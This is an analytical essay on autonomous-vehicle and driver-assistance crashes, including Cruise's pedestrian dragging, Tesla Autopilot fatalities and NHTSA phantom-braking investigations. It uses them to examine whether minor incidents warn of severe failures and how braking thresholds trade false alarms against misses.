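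Hand-written rules seem to have determined the response to the collision. Exponent describes thresholds, severity levels and a stopping manoeuvre for each kind of impact. As in Tempe, the rules received wrong information from the perception system.

Better recognition of pedestrians alone would not have prevented the second movement. After a collision, the software treated every object that wasn't a motor vehicle or similarly large as a possible person, so Exponent concluded that the intermittent labelling played no part in the decision to move. The rules allowed the car to pull over after a side impact, even one with a person. A rule requiring the car to stay still after hitting a possible person, until someone had checked, would have prevented the dragging without any improvement in the neural networks.

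### The "insane hypothetical" and the missed warnings

Some Cruise staff thought the first impact was too strange to plan for. According to Koopman, Quinn Emanuel's report records staff calling tracking the woman through the crash "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". In another internal discussion, staff said nobody could reasonably expect the Nissan to hit her and flip her into the robotaxi's lane. Kyle Vogt, then Cruise's chief executive, reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case". The day after the crash, he and the chief operating officer decided to keep the fleet on the road, although the safety and engineering teams had raised the question of grounding it.

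Koopman argues that the robotaxi had several earlier reasons to slow down. It more than doubled its speed while the woman was crossing its lane, which may have broken California's rule on taking care near pedestrians in crosswalks. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the software's forecasts showed that the two might collide. The software checked whether either would enter the robotaxi's path but didn't consider what might happen if they hit each other. When they did, the robotaxi held its speed for about a second and then accelerated gently.

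Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided the woman if it had commanded braking 0.78 seconds before it hit her, just as she landed in its lane. It commanded braking half a second later than that. An immediate response would have required very fast perception, but the software could also have reacted when the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did. The robotaxi was then about 23 metres from the point where it would hit her. Braking at 5 metres per second squared from 17.6 miles per hour, it would have needed about 6 metres to stop, or 10 with a half-second delay.

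Exponent nevertheless says in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's impact. This is hard to reconcile with its own calculation that braking that started more than two seconds after that impact could still have prevented the collision.

Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It assumed that a driver would take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to stop. The total exceeds the 2.9 seconds available before the impact, but this comparison is too pessimistic because a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. A driver who reacted in two seconds would have started braking 0.9 seconds before the impact, just early enough to avoid hitting her if they braked as hard as the robotaxi could. A driver who took three seconds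 would have hit her before braking.

Slowing down beside someone who is about to be hit doesn't require predicting their path over the roof of another car, which the staff rightly said no software could be expected to do. Koopman notes that the woman might instead have seen the Nissan coming and run back into the robotaxi's lane. The same caution would protect her in either case. The exact trigger was very rare, but a fix would also cover many situations that are more ordinary.

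Calling the crash a freak event is an even less convincing excuse for the dragging, because by then the software had to deal with a person under the car after an impact, however she had got there. The Autopian similarly objects to the phrase "edge case" because drivers hit pedestrians every day.

### How often it could recur

After the crash, Cruise spent about three weeks reviewing its past driving data and running simulations to see whether the same thing could happen again. It concluded that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. If such collisions happen once every *L* miles on average, the chance of at least one in *M* miles is 1 − e^(−*M*/*L*), by the same reasoning as for Koopman's two fleets.

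Quinn Emanuel's report cites a Cruise blog post for the fleet's record of more than five million miles "of total driving". The report gives no separate figure for driverless miles, and the total may include miles driven with a human supervisor.

| Driverless miles assumed | Chance of at least one, if one every 10 million miles | Chance of at least one, if one every 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
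| 2.5 million | 22% | 2.5% |
| 5 million | 39% | 5% |
| 100 million | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Over five million driverless miles, the fleet therefore had a 61% to 95% chance of never having a collision like this, even though every car had the defect. A clean record would have been only weak evidence that the defect didn't exist. A larger fleet driving 100 million miles a year would average one to ten such collisions a year.

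This crash doesn't establish that the true figure is near the more frequent end of the estimate. One crash in five million miles is about eight times as likely if the true figure is one every 10 million miles as it is if the figure is one every 100 million, but that comparison doesn't account for the fact that Cruise examined this defect because it had already caused a crash. The heavy-tail argument applies here on a small scale. Suppose a fleet had ten unrelated defects, each of which would injure someone once every 100 million miles. The chance that at least one would do so within five million miles is also 39%, and nobody could say beforehand which one.

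The estimate is hard to check. Cruise published only the range, without the data or the method, and didn't define "a risk of serious injury". The estimate also doesn't show how often the software misread harmless collisions, which would be more useful for deciding whether minor failures of the same kind preceded the crash.

### How common faults can be missing as a combination

Three faults can each appear often in a company's logs without ever appearing together. Suppose a fleet drives 5 million miles and passes close to a person or object 10 million times. Suppose also that its cars are always in the outermost lane, as Cruise's car was, and that they keep driving after a collision only if they lose sight of what they hit and the map is wrong. All the rates below are invented.

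| Fault | Share of close passes | Occurrences in five million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar loses an object near the car's body | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| The map mislabels the edge of the lane | 1 in 200 | 50,000 |
| The car brakes late and touches the object | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| All three together, if they are independent | 1 in 20 billion | 0.0005 |
| All three together, if lidar loses the object in half of all contacts | 1 in 40 million | 0.25 |

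The faults are not independent. A car that touches an object has to be very close to it, which is where the car's own body is most likely to block the lidar. An engineer who ignored this and multiplied the three rates would expect the combination once every 10 billion miles and would reasonably give it low priority. If the lidar loses the object in half of all contacts, the combination occurs once every 20 million miles, which is 500 times as often and within Cruise's range. Even at that rate, five million miles of logs have a 78% chance of containing no example.

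The logs would still contain a warning, because the lidar would have lost the object at the moment of impact in about 50 of the 100 contacts. An engineer who replayed all 100 would notice this, but one who counted lidar losses across all driving would see only 10,000 mostly harmless events. The dragging would be a magnified failure if those 50 contacts gave the company a reason to make a repair, and a new combination of familiar faults if they didn't.

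No published evidence shows whether Cruise's cars had earlier contacts of this kind. The company probably knew that its sensors detected objects poorly close to the car and that its maps contained mistakes, since both are common limitations of such systems. If neither had yet caused trouble after a collision, the dragging probably combined them in a way the company's logs had not recorded before. The dragging was also new relative to public crash reports, because those reports rarely describe what the software did after a collision, let alone why.

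The first impact is more likely to have had precedents. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation of Cruise, says the agency set out to learn whether the cars were careful enough around pedestrians. It had found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. The document doesn't date the incidents or say whether those cars also relied on a forecast that the person would move away. If they did, and the incidents came before the crash, the robotaxi's acceleration towards the woman was a familiar fault. The recall changed only the cars' behaviour after a collision. Cruise later ceased operations, and NHTSA closed the case without saying whether the cars had been careful enough.

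### Why minor events reveal little about behaviour after a crash

A car uses its lane-keeping software all the time, but its collision-response software only when it has hit something. Five million miles of driving can therefore provide a great deal of evidence about ordinary driving and almost none about what the car does with a person underneath it. NHTSA analysed 2,759 reports from Cruise about how its cars avoided pedestrians and how they behaved after collisions. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, but only five a collision with one.

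Even if the software had responded correctly in the other four, that would be weak evidence of reliability, because a system that failed half the time would still have a 6% chance of getting four right in a row. Near misses wouldn't help much either, because they don't test whether the software moves the car after hitting a pedestrian.

Minor collisions with other vehicles could make the pull-over rule look safer than it was, because moving out of traffic is often the right response after two cars scrape each other. The public was also more likely to complain about robotaxis that blocked streets than about ones that pulled over. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move by themselves after a collision. This is speculation about Cruise's motives, though Uber had similarly suppressed hard braking to avoid false alarms.

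If a car had earlier hit a traffic cone or a fallen bicycle, misread the impact and dragged the object as it pulled over, the incident would have revealed the same mechanism, perhaps with only a few scratches. Engineers could also have looked for the problem by putting a dummy under a test car. A person under a car is an obvious possibility after any collision with a pedestrian, so they didn't need to imagine a Nissan throwing someone across two lanes.

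Cruise's handling of the crash shows how such a failure can be missing from the records even after it happens. Twenty minutes after the crash, the company's incident team classified it as a minor collision, and they took nearly two more hours to raise the classification. Cruise's first two crash reports to NHTSA, on 3 and 11 October, left out that the car had dragged a person trapped underneath it, and the company did not include this until its third report, on 2 November.

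## Severe crashes that repeat

Some severe crashes recur in much the same form, which seems to count against the novelty thesis. If a driver dies when their car hits the side of a crossing truck, and another driver dies the same way three years later in a car with the same system, the second crash can't be novel because the first is already on record. In a series of 16 matching crashes, at most the first could be novel. If most severe crashes belonged to such series, most would be repeats, however strange the first of each kind had been.

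The argument holds only if the later crashes share a trigger and a mechanism with the earlier ones, and if an earlier severe crash belongs in the record used for comparison. Both conditions can be tested on Tesla's Autopilot, which has the best-documented series of repeated severe crashes. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so each of its crashes also involves a driver who should have been watching the road.

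### Williston and Delray Beach

On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot drove under the trailer of a truck turning left across its path. On 1 March 2019, in Delray Beach, Florida, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot drove under the trailer of a truck crossing the road from a farm driveway. Both impacts sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver. The comparison below uses two NTSB reports, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) for Williston and *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* for Delray Beach.

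| | Williston, 2016 | Delray Beach, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Four-lane divided highway with side roads and driveways | Four-lane divided highway with side roads and driveways |
| Conditions | Clear afternoon | Clear, just before dawn |
| Car's speed | 74 mph (limit 65) | 69 mph (limit 55) |
| Truck's movement | Turning left from the opposite direction | Crossing from the right at about 11 mph |
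| What the car detected | No record that it detected the truck | Camera did not track the truck consistently and never matched it with the radar |
| Collision warning or automatic braking | None | None |
| Driver's hands on the wheel | Detected for 25 seconds in 37 minutes of Autopilot | Not detected in the last 7.7 seconds |
| Driver's braking or steering | None | None |

In both cases the truck driver failed to give way. Tesla's emergency braking required the camera and the radar to detect the same obstacle. This helps prevent phantom braking (sudden, unnecessary braking), but it also means the car may not brake if either sensor misses the obstacle.

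Automatic braking's weakness with crossing traffic was well known to engineers before the fatal crash at Williston. Tesla told the NTSB that it had not designed its collision warning or emergency braking to respond to crossing traffic. After the crash, NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers and several suppliers about their emergency-braking systems, and none said it had designed a system up to the 2016 model year to brake for crossing vehicles. NHTSA also tested a Model S and a Mercedes C300 on a track, and neither responded effectively to a crossing vehicle. The agency's research on automatic braking, which began in 2007, had not produced a validated test for the two kinds of crossing collision most similar to the Williston crash.

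The two drivers used Autopilot differently. At Williston, the car showed the driver seven visual warnings to hold the wheel and sounded a chime after six of them. His last action was to raise the set speed, almost two minutes before the crash. The Delray Beach driver switched on automatic steering 9.9 seconds before the impact, and the car gave him no warning because his hands hadn't been off the wheel long enough to trigger one.

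He also had little time to react. Security video shows that the truck began to cross about four seconds before the crash, when the car was roughly 123 metres away. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, the car needed 95 metres to stop, so a driver had to start braking within about 0.9 seconds to stop before reaching the truck. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to take evasive action, which could have included steering or braking harder. Software that detected the truck as it pulled out and braked half a second later would have stopped the car with about 13 metres to spare.

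### What Tesla changed in between

At the time of the Williston crash, Autopilot could wait up to five minutes after the driver let go of the wheel before first warning them to hold it. In September 2016, Tesla cut this delay on preferred roads at speeds above 45 miles per hour to two minutes with no vehicle ahead and three minutes with one ahead. The update also locked drivers out of automatic steering after repeated warnings. By March 2019, Tesla had shortened the delay again, to about 25 seconds at the speed the Delray Beach car was traveling.

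These changes addressed the long inattention seen at Williston, but a 25-second delay was too long to help a driver who looked away for eight seconds. The later car still did not brake for crossing traffic.

The NTSB had also recommended in 2017 that the system be prevented from working on roads it wasn't designed for. Tesla's manual said that automatic steering was for limited-access roads, where traffic joins and leaves by ramps. But drivers could switch on Autopilot wherever it detected adequate lane markings, and neither crash happened on a limited-access road. Tesla didn't officially respond to the recommendation. During a later investigation, it told the NTSB that such limits don't apply to driver assistance because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use the system.

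NHTSA had closed its own investigation of Williston in January 2017 after finding no defect and no incident in which the systems "did not perform as designed". The design itself could still have been dangerous. A restriction on where Autopilot worked would probably have prevented the Delray Beach death, even if the car's perception had stayed the same. The same kind of crash happened again in July 2023. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a Model Y on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across its path, and the crash was fatal.

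### Mountain View and the driver's earlier warnings

The Mountain View crash is a better candidate for the magnification thesis. On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered left out of its lane on US Highway 101 in California and entered the gore, the triangle of road between a through lane and an exit lane. It hit a crash attenuator, a cushion that shields the end of a concrete barrier. The driver died in hospital.

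The NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs the last ten seconds before the crash. The car had been following another vehicle at about 65 miles per hour. It began to steer left 5.9 seconds before the crash, about 560 feet from the attenuator. Two seconds later it was fully inside the gore and no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so it accelerated from 62 miles per hour towards its set speed of 75. It hit the attenuator at 71 miles per hour, with about 30% more energy than it would have had at 62.

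The car gave no collision warning and didn't brake, because Tesla hadn't designed those systems to detect a crash attenuator. The driver didn't react either, and the NTSB thought a game on his phone had probably distracted him.

The NTSB blamed the steering error on limitations in the software that processed the camera images. The line between the driver's lane and the gore was faded, while the line on the far side of the gore was clearer. This may have led the software to follow the wrong line.

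Before the crash, the driver had told family and a friend that Autopilot steered towards the gore at this junction. Four days before his death, he texted the friend that it had "almost led me to hit the median again this morning". The NTSB examined 15 days of the car's logs from his morning drives and found two similar events, on 27 February and 19 March. Each time, Autopilot steered left and the driver steered back within two seconds. The logs contained no GPS positions, so investigators worked out the location from his daily routine.

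By the sorting test, this crash was a magnified failure relative to the car's own logs. The earlier events gave a reason to repair the lane-keeping software, and a successful repair would have kept the car in its lane. Those events didn't show that the car would fail to brake for the attenuator, but the car would not have reached it if it had stayed in its lane.

The crash was worse than the near misses mainly because of inattention and bad luck. In the earlier events, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel. A Toyota Prius had also crushed the attenuator 11 days before the fatal crash, and the state had not yet replaced it. The Prius driver was going more than 75 miles per hour and survived. The NTSB concluded that the Tesla driver would most likely have survived if the attenuator had been working.

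It is less clear that Tesla had the warnings. When the driver took his car to a service centre on 6 March, staff recorded his complaint about a navigation problem that affected cruise control, but they couldn't reproduce it. Tesla's cars can send log data to the company, but a driver steering back to the right isn't obviously a safety event unless someone looks at where it happened. Public records are even less useful, since two harmless swerves wouldn't produce a crash report. The NTSB found these events because it knew which driver, junction and hour of the day to search.

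### Crashes into stopped emergency vehicles

In January 2018 a Tesla on Autopilot hit a stationary fire truck in Culver City, California. The crash, described in the NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, is the earliest in a series that NHTSA began to investigate in August 2021. The agency started with 11 collisions at emergency scenes, found six more and removed one because the vehicle the Tesla hit had been parked out of traffic with its lights off. That left 16 crashes into emergency or road-maintenance vehicles.

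NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) widened the investigation to an estimated 830,000 cars. It reports that all 16 crashes happened on controlled-access highways, so restricting Autopilot to those roads would not have prevented them. In the crashes with video, the driver would have been able to see the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. Collision warnings sounded in most of the crashes, and emergency braking activated in about half. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact.

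In the 11 crashes with detailed data, all the drivers had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Of the drivers with logs, only two had received an alert to pay attention in the last five minutes, so most were supervising properly by the car's standard. A regulator who used such alerts as an early sign of danger would have missed most of these crashes.

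At least six of the 14 crashes in NHTSA's main count hurt nobody, since seven caused injuries and one was fatal. Hitting a stopped fire engine gives engineers a good reason to make a repair even if the driver is unhurt. But the agency's list doesn't identify the crashes without injuries, so it can't be used to tell whether one of them came before the fatal crash.

Tesla updated its software in autumn 2021 to improve detection of emergency lights in low light. Fortune (2022) reported that NHTSA asked why the company hadn't issued a recall. At least one crash on the agency's list happened later, in Desert Center, California, in January 2022. The list doesn't give the lighting conditions or the car's software version, so the crash doesn't prove that the update failed.

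### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

NHTSA extended its review to 956 crashes between January 2018 and August 2023 in which someone alleged that Autopilot was in use, and sorted them as follows.

| Kind of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Loss of control on a slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently switched off automatic steering without meaning to | 111 | 0 |
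| Full Self-Driving Beta in use | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |
| Excluded, because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was irrelevant or not fully on, or evidence was lacking | 377 | 15 |

After exclusions, frontal collisions make up 36% of all crashes but 13 of the 14 fatal ones. The category is very broad, covering collisions with the crossing truck in Warrenton, stopped fire engines and a child in North Carolina who was seriously injured after getting off a school bus. It groups crashes by point of impact, and they may or may not share a software fault. The figures are therefore weaker evidence against a heavy tail of unfamiliar failures than they first appear.

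The review also found that drivers usually had time to act. In 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them and for less than two seconds in only eight. In a set of 135 incidents, 82% of drivers didn't brake or braked less than a second before impact.

NHTSA also explains why Tesla's internal record is short of minor crashes. Tesla mostly receives automatic crash reports only when an air bag, a seat-belt tensioner or a similar explosive device has fired, and air bags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police record. A severe crash can also fail to trigger a report. At Williston, the air bags deployed only when the car hit a utility pole, 8.4 seconds after the trailer tore off the roof. Tesla collects other driving data, but it might never receive a crash report for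 a low-speed bump on Autopilot.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled every model equipped with any version of Autopilot. Tesla accepted in its filing that the system's controls might not be enough to keep drivers attentive. The remedy therefore addressed how drivers supervise the car, not how the car detects trucks or fire engines. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 after identifying at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. Autoevolution reported that the agency then opened a recall query to look into safety concerns that continued after the software update.

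NHTSA has separately investigated crashes in poor visibility involving Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system. Earlier, in 2022, it had closely examined 106 crashes involving Autopilot. About a quarter seemed to result mainly from using the system in places or weather where Tesla's manual warned of limitations, including rain, snow and ice.

Fog and low sun are familiar triggers, but they can lead to crashes in at least two ways. The cameras may fail to pick out an obstacle, or the software may keep driving at full speed because it hasn't registered that the cameras have become unreliable. A better detector would help with the first fault, but the second needs a visibility check that slows the car or alerts the driver. A count of crashes in fog can't show which fault is recurring.

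### The limits of the argument from repetition

After the death at Williston, nobody could reasonably offer the common defence that the next crash into a crossing truck was unforeseeable. But the magnification thesis is about warnings from minor events, and Williston wasn't minor. The Delray Beach crash may have repeated a known severe failure without any smaller event having warned of either crash. Repetition shows that someone left a severe failure unrepaired, which may have more to do with the company and its regulator than with how failures begin.

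Williston would count as magnified only if an earlier minor event had given engineers a reason to make a repair. The NTSB describes no such event, but Tesla gave it detailed data for only the 42 hours before the crash. At Mountain View, the two earlier steering errors happened four days and 24 days before the driver's death, so a 42-hour search would have missed both. The lack of known precursors at Williston is therefore weak evidence that there were none. Some Autopilot drivers had probably already braked for crossing trucks when their cars did not, but these interventions would not have appeared in crash reports.

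The weakness was already known from design documents and track tests. This is a problem for both theses, since they compare severe crashes with records of earlier events. An engineer who knows that a system can't respond to crossing traffic can predict what will happen when a truck pulls out, without first seeing a near miss. Under ISO 21448, the hazard was known, even if no incident had yet revealed it. The NTSB criticised NHTSA's oversight for much the same reason, calling it misguided because it "essentially relies on waiting for problems to occur".

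With a supervised system, the repeated failure may also be the driver's. Suppose attentive drivers intervene 99 of every 100 times the car fails to slow for a stopped vehicle. Sixteen crashes would then imply about 1,600 such failures, nearly all of them harmless and unreported. The severe crashes would be larger versions of a common error, made severe because the driver wasn't paying attention. But if the software nearly always responds to stopped vehicles and drivers nearly always rely on it, the same 16 crashes could come from a rare perception error that hardly anyone had seen. The crash count fits both explanations. If Tesla published data on how often drivers brake for obstacles the car has ignored, those data could show which is correct.

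Similar crashes may also result from different faults. The car at Williston recorded no detection of the truck, while at Delray Beach the camera's tracking was inconsistent and the sensors' readings never agreed. The cars' equipment differed too. The later car had eight cameras, three facing forward, while the NTSB mentions a single camera in its account of the earlier crash. The Model S and the Model 3 might therefore have needed different changes. The emergency-vehicle crashes vary in the same way, because a car that sounds a warning just before impact has detected something, while a car that gives no warning may have detected nothing.

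Whether the two truck crashes count as the same failure therefore depends on the repair. Blocking Autopilot on roads with cross traffic would probably have prevented both, whatever had gone wrong in perception, so they count as the same failure for that repair. If the only plausible repair was to improve detection, the published evidence can't show whether they were the same. Even so, the missing block was more than a technicality.

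### Routine for people, unfamiliar to software

Most of these crashes happened in ordinary places. Henry Liu, an engineering professor who leads the University of Michigan's Mcity research centre, similarly told Zipper (2026), in Bloomberg CityLab's *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, that in "like 95%" of cases where an automated vehicle has a disengagement or an accident, the situation is "very regular, routine" for humans. The article gives no data for the figure, so it is best read as an expert's impression.

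Even if Liu's figure is right, the software could be far more likely to fail in an unusual situation than in a routine one. Nearly all driving is routine, so most failures will happen in routine situations unless the difference in failure rates is extreme. If 99.9% of situations were routine and the software were 50 times as likely to fail in the rest, there would be 50 failures in unusual situations for every 999 in routine ones, and routine situations would account for 95% of failures.

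A situation can also be routine for a person but beyond what the software can handle. Security staff at the Delray Beach farm estimated that about 100 large commercial vehicles used its gate every day. A local driver would have expected a truck to pull out there, but Tesla had not designed its emergency braking to respond to one. People can recognise a truck from the side and work out that it will block the road, even if they have never seen that truck or that junction. A learned system may need many examples of trucks from that angle, and radar data that matches the camera's, before it brakes.

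Liu also called these situations "not challenging", but how easy a person finds a situation is a poor guide to how often the software has encountered it. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo robotaxis stopped at junctions where the traffic lights had gone dark. Most people can get through such a junction, though they seldom have to. Stopped school buses, which robotaxis have repeatedly passed, are also easy for people to handle but can still be an edge case in Koopman's sense.

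The 95% figure combines accidents with disengagements, many of which are precautionary, and most of the accidents are minor. If one in 100 of these events were severe, all the severe ones could be in the other 5%.

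## Phantom braking and the trade-off with missed braking

In nearly all the fatal Autopilot crashes that NHTSA kept in its review, the car hit something in its path. Phantom braking, which is sudden and needless braking, is the opposite error. Drivers have reported it thousands of times, usually without any harm, so it is a good test of whether frequent small errors warn of rare large ones. If they do, a car should become less likely to hit something as its phantom braking decreases, but whether this happens depends on why the phantom braking decreased.

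### What drivers reported

The largest public record of phantom braking concerns 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 February 2022 and closed it on 29 June 2026. In the typical complaint described in its closing document (NHTSA, 2026), a car travelling at highway speed with cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving on slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds. The driver saw no vehicle ahead in the lane and usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not come to a complete stop.

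These figures range from mild braking to something close to an emergency stop. Losing 10 miles per hour over three seconds is a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, while losing 20 miles per hour in one second is nearly 9.

Many of the complaints describe sunny weather and shadows on the road. NHTSA also found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data was consistent with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Drivers made the same connection in interviews for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023). One described a car that braked from 80 to about 40 miles per hour in perfect weather, nearly causing a rear-end collision. A shadow can look like a dark object in a camera image but reflects no radar, so the loss of radar is a plausible explanation, though NHTSA didn't name a cause.

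The Tesla investigation left out automatic emergency braking, a separate function that brakes when a crash seems imminent, even if a person is doing all the driving. Investigations of other makers concern that function, and its needless braking can have a different cause. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), Hyundai says that its camera software was "conservatively tuned" and could brake earlier than drivers expected. In these cases there may be a real vehicle ahead, but the software overestimates how urgent it is to brake.

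### Complaints per vehicle and why they mislead

Honda faces two investigations over emergency braking. The first covers nearly 3 million CR-Vs and Accords, according to AP's *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason*. NHTSA upgraded it in April 2024 to an engineering analysis, the last step before the agency can seek a recall. It upgraded the second, which covers the Insight and the Passport, in January 2025, according to TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem* (2025). Hyundai recalled its vehicles in May 2026.

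| Vehicles and date of figures | Vehicles covered | Complaints | Complaints per 100,000 vehicles | Crashes in all reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, June 2026 | 695,000 | 1,182 to NHTSA | 170 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord, April 2024 | Nearly 3 million | 1,294 to NHTSA | About 43 | 47 |
| Honda Insight and Passport, January 2025 | 295,125 | 106 to NHTSA | 36 | 3 |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz, May 2026 | 421,078 | 376 to Hyundai | 89 | 4 |

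Tesla owners complained to NHTSA roughly four times as often per vehicle as Honda CR-V and Accord owners, but NHTSA identified no collisions among the Tesla reports and 47 among the Honda reports. Ranking the danger by complaint rate would therefore have put the two in the wrong order.

The complaint rate also depends on whose records are counted. Tesla received 25,731 complaints, which brings the total to 25,900 once duplicates are removed. NHTSA's file held less than 5% of the known complaints. The closing document also gives a count of 3,547 unique vehicles. If that figure covers all the reports, there were about seven per vehicle on average, and none for the other 99.5% of the fleet.

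Publicity also affects the count. NHTSA had 99 complaints by the end of 2021 and 314 when it opened the investigation, though NHTSA (2022) gave 354 at the time. A letter from NHTSA to Tesla (2022) put the total at 758 by 4 May. Only 424 more arrived over the next four years. The agency noted that complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of its investigation and related press coverage. Publicity about the investigation can't explain all of the increase, because the count had tripled before the investigation began.

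Tesla released two software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. Complaints still arrived at nearly six a day from the opening of the investigation to early May, slightly faster than in the weeks before the investigation opened. Either the updates took time to work or many owners were reporting older incidents that they had only just learned were worth reporting, but we can't tell which from the dates of the complaints.

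A better measure would divide the number of incidents by the miles driven with the system on. Drivers who dislike phantom braking may stop using the system, and the driver whose car braked from 80 miles per hour didn't use it for about a month. This reduces later complaints even if the software hasn't improved. Tesla owners' complaints have since almost stopped, with 45 incidents reported in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The software has probably improved, but part of the decline could also be due to lower use and to owners no longer bothering to report incidents.

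Some complaints may also describe correct braking. A driver who hasn't noticed a hazard will mistake justified braking for phantom braking, so even a perfect system would attract some complaints. Honda told NHTSA that some customers may not have understood the system adequately. Many owners said dealers could not reproduce the problem or had told them it was normal.

### False alarms, misses and the threshold

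Phantom braking and missed braking are linked because software has to decide how much evidence of danger is enough. Suppose that it gives every scene a single danger score and brakes when the score exceeds a threshold. Harmless scenes score 0 on average and hazards score 4. Both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1, so a dark shadow may occasionally score higher than a real obstacle. If the threshold is *t* and the average hazard score is *m*, then

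false alarms = 1 − Φ(*t*) and misses = Φ(*t* − *m*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. False alarms are a share of harmless scenes, and misses are a share of hazards. The table also gives the numbers for a fleet that meets a million harmless scenes and 1,000 hazards.

| Setting | Average hazard score | Threshold | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
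| Starting point | 4 | 2 | 2.3% (22,750) | 2.3% (23) |
| Higher threshold | 4 | 3 | 0.13% (1,350) | 16% (159) |
| Better sensing | 5 | 2.5 | 0.6% (6,210) | 0.6% (6) |
| Better sensing and higher threshold | 5 | 3 | 0.13% (1,350) | 2.3% (23) |

Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 removes 94% of the false alarms but makes misses seven times as common. Better sensing separates hazards more clearly from harmless scenes, and with a threshold of 2.5 it reduces both kinds of error.

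The higher threshold causes fewer than a quarter as many false alarms as the better sensing, but about 26 times as many misses. A regulator who saw only the complaints would prefer the higher threshold, because it causes fewer false alarms. If the company makes both changes, the fleet has as many false alarms as with the higher threshold alone, but one-seventh as many misses. A drop in minor events can therefore come with a higher, lower or unchanged risk of severe ones, depending on what caused the drop.

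Companies have good reason to want a high threshold. At the starting threshold, only about 4% of the car's braking is for a real hazard, because harmless scenes are much more common than hazardous ones. Few owners would keep using such a system. At a threshold of 3, the share rises to 38%.

The best threshold depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose that there are *R* harmless scenes for every hazard, and that a miss does *H* times as much harm as a false alarm. The threshold that minimises total harm is

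*t* = *m*/2 + ln(*R*/*H*)/*m*.

With 1,000 harmless scenes per hazard and an average hazard score of 4, the best threshold is 2 if a miss is 1,000 times as harmful as a false alarm, and 3 if it is only about 18 times as harmful.

This helps explain why driver assistance and driverless software should strike different balances. If a supervising driver rescues the car from 99 of every 100 misses, the average miss does only a hundredth of the harm. The best threshold then rises from 2 to about 3.15, and the software misses about 20% of hazards. That may be a reasonable design while drivers pay attention, but a driver looking at a phone is relying on software that misses one hazard in five. (The calculation ignores the driver's ability to override false alarms, which would lower the threshold.) A driverless car has nobody to rescue it, so its designers have less room to reduce false alarms by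 accepting misses. Uber's test software nevertheless delayed hard braking by a second to avoid false alarms.

### The trade-off in real braking systems

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018), engineers at Mobileye, which makes cameras and software for driver assistance, write in *Vision Zero* that makers tune emergency braking for an extremely low rate of false alarms because sudden, hard braking is itself dangerous, and accept that the systems miss more real hazards as a result. The systems also wait until a collision is only a second or two away, which leaves less time to mistake a harmless scene for a hazard but also less time to stop.

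Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose braking earlier and more gently. If the car ahead is too close, the software applies the brakes gradually until the gap is safe again. A false alarm then barely disturbs the driver or the car behind, so *H* in the formula rises and the best threshold falls. They estimated that this could prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes. For existing systems, they cite a 64% reduction in front-to-rear crashes with injuries. The 99% was a projection by a company that sells this technology, but the reasoning behind gentler braking is sound. If a company made this change, owners might report fewer alarming incidents even though the software braked needlessly more often.

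Requiring two sensors to agree has a similar effect to raising the threshold. Suppose a camera and a radar each have a false-alarm rate of 2.3% and a miss rate of 2.3%, and their errors are independent. If the car brakes only when both detect a hazard, false alarms fall to 0.05% but misses rise to 4.5%. If it brakes when either does, the two figures swap. The Tesla in the Delray Beach crash required both sensors to detect a hazard before emergency braking.

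*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) used simulation to test a backup brake, separate from a car's main driving software, on objects crossing the car's path. It braked needlessly in 799 of 71,497 harmless trials, or 1.1%. But it commanded braking in only 26,276 of the 34,663 collisions that braking could have avoided, and missed the other 24%. The researchers chose this setup because they expected the main software to handle most crossings first.

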